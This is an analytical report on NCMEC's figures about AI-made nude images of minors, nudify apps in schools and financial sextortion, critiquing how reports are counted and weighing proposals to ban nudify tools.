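# NCMEC's warnings about nudify apps, fake nudes of minors and sextortion

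## NCMEC, its tip line and what its AI figures count

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private American nonprofit, founded in 1984, that helps find missing children and runs the national tip line for online child sexual exploitation. Congress has given it some of its duties, and the federal government and private companies fund it. Since 2023, NCMEC has warned that people are using generative AI (software that produces images, video or text on request) to make fake nude pictures of real children. Classmates pass these pictures around schools, and blackmailers threaten to publish them. Journalists and members of Congress have relied on NCMEC's counts to judge how fast the problem is growing, often without knowing what NCMEC was counting.

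Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is NCMEC's term for images and videos that meet the federal legal definition of child pornography. A deepfake nude is a fabricated nude or sexual image of a real, identifiable person. A nudify app is an app or website that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into such an image. Sextortion means threatening to expose sexual images of someone unless they meet a demand, and in financial sextortion the demand is for money. Not every deepfake nude of a minor is CSAM, because an image can show nudity without meeting the legal definition.

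### How a report reaches the police

NCMEC opened the CyberTipline in 1998. The public can report by web form or phone, but companies send almost all reports. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, 170,193 came from the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent the rest, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

NCMEC's staff add what information they can to a report, especially where the offence seems to have happened, and pass it on. In the United States it may go to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces or to another local, state or federal agency. Most reports go abroad, as 77% of those in 2025 concerned users outside the country. Staff marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent that year. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it has enough detail for police to act on, and "informational" if it has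 too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. Together these exceed the number of reports it received, and NCMEC does not explain the difference.

Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM once they become aware of it. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended that duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, meaning contact with a child over the internet with intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction. NCMEC classifies sextortion as online enticement. The Act also raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the new law.

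Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out in a March 2026 letter quoting NCMEC that the law does not specify what a company must put in its report. A company can therefore meet its obligation with a report that contains nothing police can use. Much of the trouble with the AI figures comes from this gap in the law.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC began tracking generative AI in January 2023. Its overview page, *Generative AI (GAI)*, lists 4,700 reports that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. All three figures are counts of CyberTipline reports with any link to generative AI, which NCMEC calls a "nexus". A report may concern an AI-made picture, a chatbot conversation, a typed request for an illegal image, or an old photograph of real abuse found in data for training an AI model. The reports do not correspond one to one with children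 or images.

NCMEC has publicised the 1,325% rise from 2023 to 2024. Its policy paper *Briefly* attributes part of the rise to more AI companies filing reports and to companies reporting more kinds of conduct. More than 70% of the 2023 reports came from mainstream social media and storage platforms, which NCMEC took as a sign that most AI companies were not reporting at all. The count started so low that it was going to rise steeply once AI companies began reporting, regardless of what offenders did.

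In September 2025, NCMEC published half-year figures for the first time, in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”*. It counted 440,419 generative AI reports from January to June, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024. John Shehan, the senior vice president who oversees its work on exploited children, said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". The post did not break the AI figure down by company or type.

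The New York Times had already published some of that breakdown in July 2025. It put the half-year total at 485,000 and named the main sources as Amazon, with 380,000 reports, and OpenAI, with 75,000. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculates Amazon's share as at least 78%. Using NCMEC's later total of 440,419, it would be 86%, but that total is inconsistent with the Times's figures, since Amazon's and OpenAI's reports alone add up to 455,000. Amazon's share can therefore only be estimated at roughly four fifths.

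### What Amazon was reporting

Bloomberg found in January 2026 that Amazon's reports to NCMEC came from checks on its AI training data. The Star also published the investigation, as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon had been gathering images and videos from the public web to train its AI models. Before using them, it ran software that compared each file with a database of known abuse images, and it reported every match to NCMEC. According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The Times had run its story under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", and for six months most people thought Amazon's reports were about such images.

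Many of the reports did not concern abuse either. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had set the software to flag too much rather than too little. It later had people check the matches and reported the results to the Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter of 22 April (Amazon, 2026). Of the 1,098,047 reports it had made from training data in 2025, 4,376 were confirmed as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them.

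NCMEC published its annual report for 2025 a month after that letter, and the 1.5 million is still there. The passage on AI does set Amazon's reports apart and notes that they held no actionable information, but it describes them as detections of "potential CSAM" and leaves out the retraction. This is how NCMEC divides the total:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
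| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate AI-made CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation by chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to tell what | over 133,000 |

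These rows add up to about 1.43 million, so some 70,000 reports are missing from the breakdown, more than rounding can account for.

NCMEC's preferred figure for actual misuse is "more than 182,000" reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The last group makes up four fifths of the total, and NCMEC describes it inconsistently. On its overview page, NCMEC says these users employed AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, but in its March 2026 post it says they used AI to "alter or manipulate" one. Altering a file produces a new abusive image. Engaging with one might only mean uploading it to a chatbot, which is serious and may well be a crime but doesn't create an AI-made image. Only the 7,000 reports plainly involve finished AI-made CSAM.

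Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, still six times the 2024 figure of 67,000. Childlight, a child safety research institute, now cites "more than 400,000" for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The real increase may be larger, because Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon marked those as AI-related, they made up nearly half of that year's figure, and excluding them too would make the 2025 total about eleven times the 2024 total.

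The count did grow a great deal, but a handful of companies can change it substantially. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). More than 90% of them were useless to police until xAI resent them with fuller information about its users. By June 2026 xAI had filed another 127,000. The committee does not say how many of xAI's reports NCMEC classed as AI-related, but it is probably most of them, since the company's main product is a chatbot.

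### The critics and NCMEC's reply

Pfefferkorn sent her letter to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg's story appeared. Her main complaint was about the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a new AI-made image, a text prompt or an old photograph in a training set, and NCMEC cannot tell the three apart unless the company adds an explanation. She and her colleagues had interviewed NCMEC about this in February 2025, so the organisation knew of the ambiguity well before it published the half-year figures. The misreading had meanwhile reached Congress, where a press release for a Senate bill cited NCMEC when describing an alarming spread of AI-generated material.

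Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* blames Amazon, NCMEC and the press. The Times had corrected its story a day after publication to explain that the 485,000 reports covered attempts to create material as well as finished material, but the correction was still wrong about most of them.

NCMEC answered Pfefferkorn within a day. It said it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting systems to allow more detailed reports. It also said that companies decide almost entirely what to disclose, and that no form can make up for what they withhold. It said Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hash values (the short codes that identify a file). NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon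 discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

NCMEC's reply fairly explains why it could not tell what Amazon had found, but it is a weaker defence of the September post. The Times had already printed Amazon's share by then, and NCMEC could have added a sentence to the post saying that a single company was behind most of the rise.

Pfefferkorn goes too far in the other direction when she concludes that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-made CSAM. She relied on a remark to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later NCMEC published the breakdown above, which included about 330,000 reports from everyone except Amazon. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, but everyone except Amazon still sent 12,000 of those.

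Amazon now has people check each match before reporting it and includes the web address where it found the file, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The total for 2026 could therefore be far below 1.5 million even if more people are making these images.

### Victims and files

Two of NCMEC's other numbers are more reliable, because its own staff or the police had to establish something about each case. The first is the number of identified victims of AI-made CSAM, which is more than 275. NCMEC gives the period as "since 2023" in its annual report and as 2024 and 2025 on its overview page. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. The number is a minimum because it excludes children who have not been identified.

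The second figure is a count of files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies flagged just over 11,000 in the same period, although the form has let them do so since October 2023. NCMEC presents the gap as evidence that companies are not doing their part, which seems right. A tally based only on companies' flags would also have missed more than 90% of what the staff found. For scale, the staff labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone.

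### A fake nude in a school

Suppose a boy makes a deepfake nude of a girl in his class and sends it to twenty friends. If her parents go to the school and the matter ends there, the CyberTipline receives no reports. If her mother fills in the web form, it receives one. If the picture spreads to several platforms and each detects it in several accounts, it may receive dozens. The count also depends on how companies file their reports. Discord told the Senate that it would start grouping its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

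Any of these reports would enter the AI figures only if someone recognised the picture as a fake and marked it as one. Even then, it would be impossible to pick out later. The public form, NCMEC's *CyberTipline Report*, has categories such as enticement, trafficking and CSAM, but none for fake nudes or incidents at school. In the 2025 breakdown, the boy's picture might be counted among the 7,000 or the 133,000. If it showed nudity but fell short of CSAM, it might be missing from the victim and file counts. NCMEC writes in its annual report that it is tracking cases of classmates using nudify apps, but it gives no number.

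Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) of Georgia wrote to NCMEC in June asking for its definition of "generative AI nexus", yearly counts of reports on AI-made CSAM "including the use of 'nudifying' applications", and the number of AI-related reports in Georgia that NCMEC had classed as school incidents. The Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026) later gave figures for all AI-made CSAM, including material made with nudify apps. Georgia's state police received 14 such reports in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026. 95.5 WSB's *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia* (2026) put the increase at more than 3,000%, which compares three months of 2026 with all of 2023. The figures do not show how many of the 448 reports began with a photo of a classmate.

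## Nudify apps and fake nudes of classmates

In March 2024 NCMEC knew of at least three cases in which boys had used nudify tools on girls at their schools. Members of the public had reported them, according to *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes*, Shehan's (2024) written testimony to a House subcommittee. Many of the cases involved hundreds of images of several girls, and the images had spread on social media. No nudify service had registered with the CyberTipline, sent it a report or talked to NCMEC about prevention, so NCMEC could learn of a school case only if a family, a school or a social media company reported it.

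Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the girls targeted at Westfield High School in New Jersey in October 2023, testified at the same hearing, but nobody from the school did. She told members that the school had read the girls' names over the intercom, refused her daughter a counsellor and suspended one boy for a day (House Oversight Committee, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes*, 2024).

The largest case NCMEC has written about is in Cascade, Iowa, where boys made fake nudes of 44 girls at one high school from photos the girls had posted online. NCMEC's *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that the authorities charged four male classmates as juveniles. The girls complained in a joint statement that the school had warned their parents not to talk about it, and that nobody checked on them the next day, when some had to sit beside the boys. The district's superintendent said that the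 incident had not happened at the school and that "the laws are behind". But in 2024, the year before, Iowa had made it a crime to create AI-generated sexual content of minors, and the school could have fixed much of what the girls complained about.

NCMEC's article on Cascade also cites its generative AI reports from the first half of 2025, but most of those came from Amazon and contain very little information about schools. In *AP report*, an Associated Press article on deepfakes in schools, Hollingsworth (2026) mistook all the generative AI reports for reports of AI-generated abuse images.

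In February 2026 NCMEC joined more than 100 organisations in calling for a global ban on nudify tools. That August it published an alert for parents, the *Back-to-School Checklist* (2026). The alert describes a growing number of incidents in schools across the country, most often among classmates aged 14 to 17, but gives no count.

### When a fake nude is CSAM

The federal definition of child pornography, in section 2256(8) of title 18 of the US Code, covers some altered pictures as well as photographs of real abuse. An altered image counts if it makes an identifiable child appear to be engaging in "sexually explicit conduct". That term covers sexual acts and also the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, which courts judge by factors such as the pose, the setting and the focus of the picture. A fake that shows a girl in a sexual act therefore meets the definition, but one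 that only removes her clothes and leaves her standing as she was in the original photo may not.

Shehan raised this gap with Congress. He said it was unclear whether an AI-made nude of a child, without other evidence, was a crime or gave the child grounds to sue, especially when the maker was also a minor. He asked for remedies that would cover nude images outside the definition.

Others have oversimplified the law. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, treats every deepfake nude of a minor as CSAM. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, made the opposite mistake at the 2024 hearing when he told the committee that a prosecution required a real photograph of abuse. The Scientific American column *Teens Are Spreading Deepfake Nudes of One Another. It’s No Joke*, written by a researcher, correctly notes that the legal definition includes images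 manipulated to show a recognisable child in an explicit act or pose.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 has since narrowed the gap by making it a federal crime to publish nude or explicit images of a child, real or fake. The law deals with publishing, so if a boy makes an image that is nude but not explicit and shows it to nobody, whether he has committed a crime depends largely on his state's law.

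The federal definition makes no exception for young offenders. *In Deep Trouble*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns that the penalties can include prison and sex offender registration whatever the offender's age (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024). A minor's age mostly affects how the authorities handle the case. The Iowa boys went into the juvenile system. In Miami, police arrested two boys aged 13 and 14 on felony charges. The Scientific American columnist describes these as the first known arrests of children over deepfake nudes. In Westfield, according to Mani, the boys' statements were unusable in court because police sat in on the school's interviews without the boys' parents present.

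### How common it is

Independent evidence comes from three sets of surveys and one collection of press reports. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) asked young Americans about themselves and people they knew. Laird and colleagues asked students and teachers what they had heard at school. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys conducted with Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT. In *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers*, the publication Indicator worked with WIRED to map school cases reported in the press.

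| Source | Who or what it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, online, autumn 2024 | Personally knows someone targeted while under 18 | 13% (12% of those aged 13 to 17) |
| Thorn | The same people | Has ever been a target | 6% (also 6% of those aged 13 to 17) |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,316 US public high school students, online, summer 2024 | Heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year | 15% |
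| Laird and colleagues | 1,006 US public school teachers, grades 6 to 12 | The same | 11% |
| UNICEF | Children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Had their own image turned into a sexual deepfake in the past year | At least 1.2 million children, and 1 in 25 in some countries |
| Indicator | Press reports worldwide | Cases in schools | 88 cases in 28 countries, over 640 children |

The CDT survey's estimate of 2.3 million high school students counts those who had heard about such an image. In a school of 1,000 students, several hundred may hear about a picture of one victim. Some of the people depicted were teachers. CDT's much larger figure of 40% covers deepfakes of any kind, including harmless ones. That figure was 36% in the following year's survey, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

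Thorn's 6% is harder to interpret. If classmates had made all of those images, an average school of 1,000 students would have about 60 victims, more than Cascade had, and it would be strange that only 15% of high school students had heard of a case. Part of the explanation is that Thorn asked whether anyone had "ever" made such an image, so the 6% includes images made by strangers and blackmailers, and images that hardly anybody saw.

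Some of the answers may also be wrong. The highest rates in Thorn's survey were among women aged 18 to 20 and boys aged 13 and 14, at 10% each. The rate among girls aged 13 and 14 was 4%. Yet the victims in the reported school cases are overwhelmingly girls, and 51% of the CDT students who knew of a sexual deepfake had heard of more cases involving girls, compared with 14% who had heard of more involving boys. Thorn's younger group included only 146 boys, so perhaps 15 of them said yes, and a few joke answers would change the result considerably. Thorn says the finding needs further investigation. The survey can also miss victims, since a child may not know that an image exists.

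UNICEF's surveys have the strongest design. They were nationally representative, covered at least 91% of each country and asked about a single year. The figure of 1.2 million children is a projection from a sample, although UNICEF's word "disclosed" makes it sound like a count. The figure also includes images made by anyone, not just by classmates.

The press count is far too low, as Indicator acknowledges, because many of the articles do not say how many children were affected. It also includes only cases that reached a reporter. The known victims in Cascade, Westfield and Beverly Hills alone come to about 90, a seventh of the worldwide total. Of the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, only 34% had told a parent or other trusted relative, 23% had reported it to their school and 21% had gone to the police. Among respondents who had never been targeted, 62% expected to tell a parent. NCMEC and the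 press both depend on somebody coming forward, so both will miss most cases.

None of this shows how fast the problem is growing. A 2023 Thorn survey found that 11% of children aged 9 to 17 believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. In 2024, 7% of the teenagers Thorn surveyed said they personally knew someone who had made such an image of another minor. The questions and age groups differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the 2023 result as one in ten minors "knowing" such peers, although the children reported only a belief. NCMEC may well be right that school incidents are increasing, but its evidence comes from its own casework.

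### What a 13-year-old can download

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (19 October 2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested how well the companies enforce this ban. It set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. It ran 14 searches from each account and tried the first 15 apps that came up, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

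Apple and Google blocked some of the most obvious searches, but the test accounts could still reach 135 apps capable of producing nude or sexual images. Parental controls, which required a parent to approve each download, made little difference because the companies base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. A parent could easily approve one that looked suitable for a child. Both stores also showed the test accounts ads for such apps.

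The group reports 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue for the 135 apps. Those are worldwide totals for everything the apps do, and the searches included ordinary terms for photo and video editing, so the totals don't show how many people, or how many children, make fake nudes. The test shows that a child can get these tools easily, but it didn't measure how many try.

Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple added a rule against apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Google said it had restricted related searches and suspended the apps that broke its policy. Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones.

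### The case for a ban

INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, led the February 2026 statement. As NCMEC's *No to Nudify* (2026) describes it, the statement asks governments to prohibit nudify tools and make them "universally inaccessible", and asks companies to ban the apps and remove the images. The argument for this rests on four premises:

- People use these tools to make sexual images of real children.
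- The images harm the children, even though they are fake.
- The tools have no legitimate use that could outweigh the harm.
- Removing images and punishing their makers comes too late, so the law has to reach the tools themselves.

The school cases establish the first premise, and there is also good evidence for the second. Indicator quotes one victim's parents, who told USA Today that their once sociable daughter had become afraid to go to the grocery store in case other customers had seen the images. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people thought deepfake nudes harmed the person shown. Among the 9% who disagreed, the most common reason was that the image was fake, but that helps little if the victim cannot prove it.

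The fourth premise is fair, though it also applies to most other crimes. The Cascade girls had to face their classmates the next morning, whatever a court might later do. The app store test showed that voluntary rules have not kept the tools away from children either.

Gavin Portnoy, NCMEC's vice president of communications, states the third premise bluntly: "There is no responsible way to deploy them". This is easy to accept for an app that only undresses people in photos, but much harder to apply to a general image editor that can also do it. NCMEC itself said in its August alert that free AI image generators and chatbots can make these pictures. The 24 people in Thorn's survey who admitted making deepfake nudes named general-purpose editing software as well as AI apps. A law against products sold for nudifying would miss all of these general-purpose tools, while a law against any software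 capable of it could cover ordinary photo editors.

Downloadable models make enforcement even harder, because a ban doesn't remove the copies people already have. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that no central authority can restrict what someone does with an image model on their own computer, and that users can remove its safety features.

Supporters can reply that a ban could be useful in schools even if it doesn't stop skilled, determined adults. Before these apps existed, making a convincing fake took time, a computer and some technical ability. The 24 people in Thorn's sample who had made fakes mostly found their tools through social media (71%) or a search engine (53%), and some said they had acted out of curiosity or on a dare. The percentages are rough because the group is so small, but such people seem more likely to give up if the tool is hard to find. The Scientific American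 columnist thinks eradicating the apps is unrealistic but still favours going after their developers.

That reply works only if the mainstream chatbots refuse. Otherwise a boy who can't find a nudify app will use the chatbot already on his phone. A better ban would therefore define prohibited tools by what they produce, as Apple's new rule does, and require makers of general tools to build in safeguards. UNICEF also asks AI developers for such safeguards. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research suggesting that carefully filtering training data makes a model harder to misuse later, although older models trained without that filtering remain easy to get.

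### Punishing the children who make them

Schools already punish students heavily for sexual deepfakes. Laird and colleagues found that among teachers who knew of a case at their school, 71% said the school had expelled a student, suspended one for more than three days or referred one to the police. Police referral was the most common response, at 38%. About a ninth of the teachers surveyed knew of a case, so these percentages are based on roughly 110 people. Parents preferred teaching the offender about the harm, and 17% favoured involving the police for a first offence. Students were harsher, and 42% did not think jail was too severe.

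Help for victims was much rarer. 10% of students said their school had provided resources for getting such images taken down, and the same share said it had provided counselling. Education Week (2026) reported in August 2026 that experts also complained that punishment had received more attention than prevention or support. Schools can also punish the wrong child. At a Louisiana middle school, according to Hollingsworth, one of the girls was expelled for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images. The authorities later charged two boys.

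The Scientific American columnist argues against prosecuting children at all. She says young adolescents may see the image as a prank and not foresee how far copies will travel, and that the juvenile justice system does them lasting damage. She would still hold them accountable, for instance through restorative justice, in which the offender hears from the victim and has to make amends. But leniency can leave victims feeling abandoned, as Mani's account of the one-day suspension suggests. Laird and colleagues accept that the police can be a deterrent but think they should not be the main response.

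This worry applies more to some of the laws NCMEC has sought than to a ban on nudify tools. Extending criminal law to images that show only nudity protects more victims, but it also means a 14-year-old could be charged over more kinds of images. A ban on the tools avoids that problem because it applies to developers and app stores.

American legislators have mostly targeted images and the people who make or share them. At least half the states passed laws on deepfakes in 2025, some of which cover simulated CSAM, and the Louisiana case is believed to be the first prosecution under that state's new law. Some other governments are targeting the apps themselves. Australia announced in September 2025 that it would restrict access to nudify apps, and Britain announced plans in December 2025 to make creating or supplying them an offence. The new British offence would apply to the supplier, while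 a teenager who used the app would still be subject to the existing law on images.

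## AI-made images in financial sextortion

Blackmailers, as well as classmates, make fake nudes of minors. NCMEC has warned since 2024 that AI lets blackmailers demand money from children who never sent anyone a picture. It has good evidence that financial sextortion is common and increasing, but it has published much less about how often AI is involved.

### The older crime and the newer one

Girls were the victims in 78% of the sextortion reports in an NCMEC analysis covering 2013 to 2016. The offenders usually wanted more sexual images, and only 7% asked for money. In a 2015 survey of victims, 59% knew the offender in person, often as an ex-partner or schoolmate. These figures come from Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), a study of CyberTipline reports conducted with NCMEC.

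Financial sextortion rose sharply in 2022, and its victims are mostly teenage boys. Typically a stranger poses as an attractive person about the boy's age, sends him a nude picture and asks for one in return, or suggests a video call. Once the stranger has an image, he threatens to send it to the boy's family and friends unless the boy pays. The threats are so similar across reports that the offenders seem to be working from scripts. Of the reports linked to a country, 47% were linked to Nigeria or Ivory Coast, although the recorded country is sometimes the victim's. The median demand was $390 and the median payment $100. Gift cards and Cash App were the most commonly mentioned payment methods.

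Offenders still demand sexual images as well as money. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (Thorn, 2025) uses the same survey as Thorn's work on deepfake nudes. Of the 1,200 respondents, 285 said they had experienced sextortion before they turned 18. Among the women and girls in that group, 43% had faced demands for more sexual images and 13% for money. Among the men and boys, 29% had faced demands for images and 36% for money.

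### The yearly counts

NCMEC (2024) counted 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000, or an average of 137 a day, in 2025. Sextortion of all kinds accounted for more than 80,000 reports in 2025.

Like the AI figures, these are counts of reports, not children, and the 2022 figure is probably too low. Thorn and NCMEC reviewed eight sample weeks from that year and found 4,366 sextortion reports, only 44% of which NCMEC's staff had labelled as sextortion at first. At that weekly rate, there would have been about 28,000 sextortion reports in 2022, most of them probably financial. Some of the jump in 2023 may therefore be due to better labelling. NCMEC had also alerted platforms to the problem in June 2022, and the platforms' reports rose sharply from about that time.

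The REPORT Act's duty to report enticement, including sextortion, may also have raised the count. Enticement reports rose 158% in 2025, but the daily average for financial sextortion rose only 37%, possibly because Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat were already reporting many such cases before the law required it. British figures also point to a real increase. When the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse images, published *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, reports to a British removal service in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total, and 95% of them involved boys.

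According to NCMEC's latest annual report, at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States have died by suicide since 2021 after blackmailers targeted them. The figure includes only deaths that NCMEC has heard about, and NCMEC does not separate cases involving real images from those involving fake ones.

### What Thorn and NCMEC found in the reports

For the 2024 study, researchers used more than 15 million CyberTipline reports of all kinds, taken from two weeks of every February, May, August and November between August 2020 and August 2023. They started with the reports that NCMEC's staff had already labelled as sextortion, then used machine learning to flag other likely cases, which they checked by hand. They coded each case for details such as what the offender demanded, which platforms he used and how he got the image. They saw only the text of the reports, not attached files such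 as screenshots of chats.

In the last year of the sample, Thorn found an average of 812 sextortion reports a week. Of these, 348 contained an explicit demand for money. Another 208 had vaguer demands, but Thorn counted them as "likely financial" because of a link to Nigeria or Ivory Coast. The two groups total 556 a week, or at least 28,000 a year. Including the 208 relies on an assumption about where financial sextortion gangs operate, which is reasonable because many of the threats closely matched those in the explicit cases. In the remaining 256, the offender wanted something other than money or the text did not make the demand clear.

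The study's best-known finding is that 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17. This figure comes from a separate set of 3,600 cases that NCMEC had analysed, including some from outside the sample weeks, and covers only victims whose age and sex were recorded. The researchers warn that other kinds of sextortion may be undercounted because NCMEC was looking for financial sextortion when it tracked reports from the public. Girls threatened by an ex-partner are also more likely to go to the local police than to NCMEC. The 90% figure therefore fairly describes the financial cases NCMEC sees, but not sextortion as a whole. In Thorn's survey, 21% of teenage girls and 19% of teenage boys said they had experienced sextortion.

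The weekly totals also depend heavily on a few companies. Instagram filed 57% of the company reports in the study. By August 2023, the typical delay between an incident and a report from Instagram or Facebook had grown from days to more than a month. Thorn thinks a dip in reports in May 2023 was due more to slow processing than to any drop in the crime. The researchers did not check whether several reports concerned the same child.

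### Does a blackmailer still need a real picture?

Shehan told Congress in March 2024 that offenders previously had to trick children into sharing a sexual image before blackmailing them. With AI, he said, offenders only need an ordinary photo from social media. NCMEC was more cautious in September 2025, writing that enticement is "not always necessary" and that offenders are "increasingly" making explicit images from a child's face.

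The 2024 study gives some idea of how common AI-made images were in financial sextortion at the start of the AI boom. About 31% of the sextortion reports included information on how the offender got the image. In 82% of those, there were signs that the child had sent an image in exchange for one from the offender. Thorn's web summary gives this figure as 70%, but the 82% in the full PDF fits the other numbers better, because it works out at 25% of all reports, the same share the study gives elsewhere for offers to exchange images.

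Fake images appeared in 11% of the reports that had this information, or about 3.4% of all sextortion reports. Most of these fakes did not involve AI. The offender put an ordinary photo of the child's face next to a nude photo of somebody else with no face showing, and claimed that the child had sent both. AI-made images were counted together with ordinary photo editing, and the combined category made up less than half of the fakes, so AI was involved in at most about 1.7% of all reports.

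That is a low estimate, because 69% of the reports contained no information on where the image came from. If fakes were just as common in those, the true share would be 11%, with AI involved in perhaps 5% at most. Thorn also took victims at their word, but noted that some might say an image was fake because they were ashamed of having sent it. The last reports the team fully coded were from August 2023, and image generators have become much better and easier to use since then.

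The study also shows that Shehan's account of the past was too simple. Blackmailers could already threaten a child without getting a picture from them, by using a photo of someone else's body. Victims mentioned hacking in another 6% of the reports with information. AI makes fake photos more convincing. A boy may be able to show that a faceless photo isn't of him, but that is harder when the fake has his face.

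### Evidence that blackmailers use AI

Shehan described two financial cases in his testimony. In the first, a blackmailer told a child that he had used AI to make a sexual video of them and demanded $850 in Bitcoin. The message Shehan reproduced does not prove that the video existed, so the threat could have been a bluff. In the second, a stranger sent a child fake explicit photos and a video and threatened to show them to the child's Instagram friends. The child thought they looked frighteningly real and gave the stranger their debit card details. This second case shows that a child can become a victim without ever sending a nude, but not how often this happens.

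The FBI had already reported in its June 2023 warning, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, that since April more sextortion victims had been describing fakes made from their social media posts, from pictures they had sent on request or from video chats. The warning covers adults as well as children and gives no numbers. It also describes offenders who used fakes to demand real sexual images.

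Fallon McNulty of NCMEC described similar cases in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (December 2025). She said scammers were contacting children who had never spoken to them and showing them AI-made images based on a profile picture. She also said that since late 2023, blackmail that once took days or years could be over in hours. But the speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because Thorn's researchers had already found scripted threats and payment deadlines in cases where the boy had sent a real picture.

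Of these sources, only Thorn's survey measures how often AI was used. Of the 285 victims, 13% (about 37 people) said that someone had used AI to make a deepfake nude of them and then threatened to share it. If they answered consistently, they make up nearly half of the 82 respondents who said they had been the target of a deepfake nude. Blackmail would then be a large part of the deepfake problem, and a count of school incidents could easily miss it.

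| Source | Share of what | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn and NCMEC's study | All sextortion reports in the sample, August 2020 to August 2023 | Fake image of any kind | 3.4% |
| The same study | Only reports with information on how the offender got the image | Fake image of any kind | 11% |
| Thorn's survey | 285 people aged 13 to 20 who experienced sextortion as minors, asked in autumn 2024 | AI deepfake of the victim | 13% |
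| The same survey | The same people | Someone else's photo passed off as the victim | 23% |

The table does not establish a rise from 3.4% or 11% to 13%, because the study and the survey count different cases. A fake appears in the study only if a victim or a company reported the case and mentioned the fake in writing. The survey also includes people who never told anyone. If blackmailers used deepfakes on one victim in eight, but only a few of those victims mentioned it when they reported, the survey would find about 13% and the reports would show much less, even if both covered the same month.

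The survey also includes the older kind of sextortion. More than a third of the victims knew the offender in person, and only 22% had faced a demand for money. The 13% would count a girl whose ex-boyfriend threatened her with a deepfake, but her case isn't evidence of what gangs abroad are doing. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of the 37 may also have been threatened with real pictures.

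The survey's overall rate is also somewhat uncertain. It found that 20% of those aged 13 to 17 had experienced sextortion, while Thorn's survey a year earlier had found 6% among children aged 9 to 17. Thorn thinks the crime has grown, but notes that the question came near the start of the new survey and at the end of the old one. The younger children in the earlier survey probably account for some of the gap as well.

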